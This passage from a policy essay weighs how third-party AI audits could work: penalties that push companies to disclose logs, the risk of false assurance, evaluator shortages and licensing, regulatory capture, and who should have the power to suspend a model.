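The company will therefore hand over its logs only if a finding of insufficient evidence would hurt it more than disclosure. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the logs contain a serious fault, which would cost the company 100 if it came out. Handing them over then has an expected cost of 30. If a finding of insufficient evidence costs only 20 in lost customers, the company will withhold them. If a regulator treats missing evidence as severely as a fault, refusal costs 100 and the company will hand them over. The penalty has to exceed 30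 in this example, and higher still for a company that already knows its logs are bad.

The FRONTIER Act has a more direct penalty. A developer that denies an IVO access would owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation, and a court could order it to comply. The fine would be substantial for a company that just met the revenue threshold, which would take in about $4.6 million a day. A company with ten times the revenue might accept the fine during an important launch.

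### False assurance

An audit can do harm if people trust a product more than the auditor's evidence justifies. Kalkar and colleagues cite credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top grade. Investors relied on those grades when they bought securities backed by risky mortgages. Many of them might have been more careful without any ratings.

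The risk is greater for AI because auditing methods are less settled. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but few exist for AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise, in which companies produce the right documents without becoming safer.

Their answer is to state the assurance level and its limits in every report. This should help regulators and insurers, who can learn what AAL-1 means. It will probably help ordinary customers less, since disclosure did little to protect people in the experiments by Cain and colleagues. Assigning evaluators addresses the cause more directly, because a company that cannot choose its evaluator cannot shop around for a good grade. This objection applies most strongly to laws like Illinois's, which require audits but let developers choose the auditor.

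But doing without audits would not avoid the problem, because customers may also put too much trust in the safety claims that developers already publish.

### Scarce evaluators and licences

Two industry associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), opposed a Massachusetts proposal for yearly audits starting in 2027, arguing that it raised serious practical problems. A shortage of evaluators is one such problem. Kalkar and colleagues write that few people are qualified, that many of them move in the same circles as developers' staff, and that no standards or institutions yet exist to certify them.

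METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about two and a half people 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, to answer one question at one company. At roughly that rate, answering six such questions at five companies twice a year would take 1,650 person-weeks, or about 37 people working 45 weeks each. That is a lot for such a small field, but a government could plausibly train that many in a few years. Re-tests and surprise inspections would require more people.

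Lawmakers can also give the field time to grow. Illinois's audits start in 2028 at the earliest, and the FRONTIER Act's assessments would begin up to a year after the department licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting small specialists work together under one lead organisation and spending part of the fund on training.

Licensing might make the shortage worse by favouring organisations that can handle the paperwork. If only three IVOs held licences, they would probably share the same methods and blind spots, and the government would hesitate to revoke one's licence if the other two had no spare staff. One benefit of scarcity is that a developer with only two alternatives could not easily dismiss an evaluator it dislikes. Kalkar and colleagues would limit the damage by licensing small IVOs for narrow kinds of work, with requirements proportionate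 to their size, and by reserving grants for new entrants.

Heavy rules could also protect the biggest developers from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Large companies can afford an audit more easily than small ones. But the strictest parts of the FRONTIER Act would apply only to the largest developers, so for now they would cost Anthropic and OpenAI more than any start-up.

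### Who should be able to stop a model

An evaluator with a veto could not be ignored, but Laffont and Tirole's reasoning implies that it would face much more pressure, and Aghion and Tirole's implies that it would probably receive less information.

The FRONTIER Act and Kalkar and colleagues' plan both avoid this by leaving the decision to somebody else. The IVO reports an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Secretary decides whether to suspend the model. This shifts some of the pressure to the Secretary, who has a larger staff and answers to Congress but is also easier for a powerful company to lobby. The IVO still faces the rest, because the process starts when it calls a risk "imminent" in its report. An IVO that feared a fight could describe the same danger as serious but not imminent, and the developer would then only have to reply in writing.

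A high threshold for government action would make that temptation matter more often. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most of what evaluators have found so far, such as weak monitoring or an overconfident risk report, would fall well below that threshold.

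Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce how much depends on individual findings. Evaluators would get time to work whether or not they had already found anything alarming, so a developer could not shorten the wait by persuading them to soften a report. Someone would still have to decide which models were "much stronger" than their predecessors, and developers would have an incentive to dispute that decision instead.
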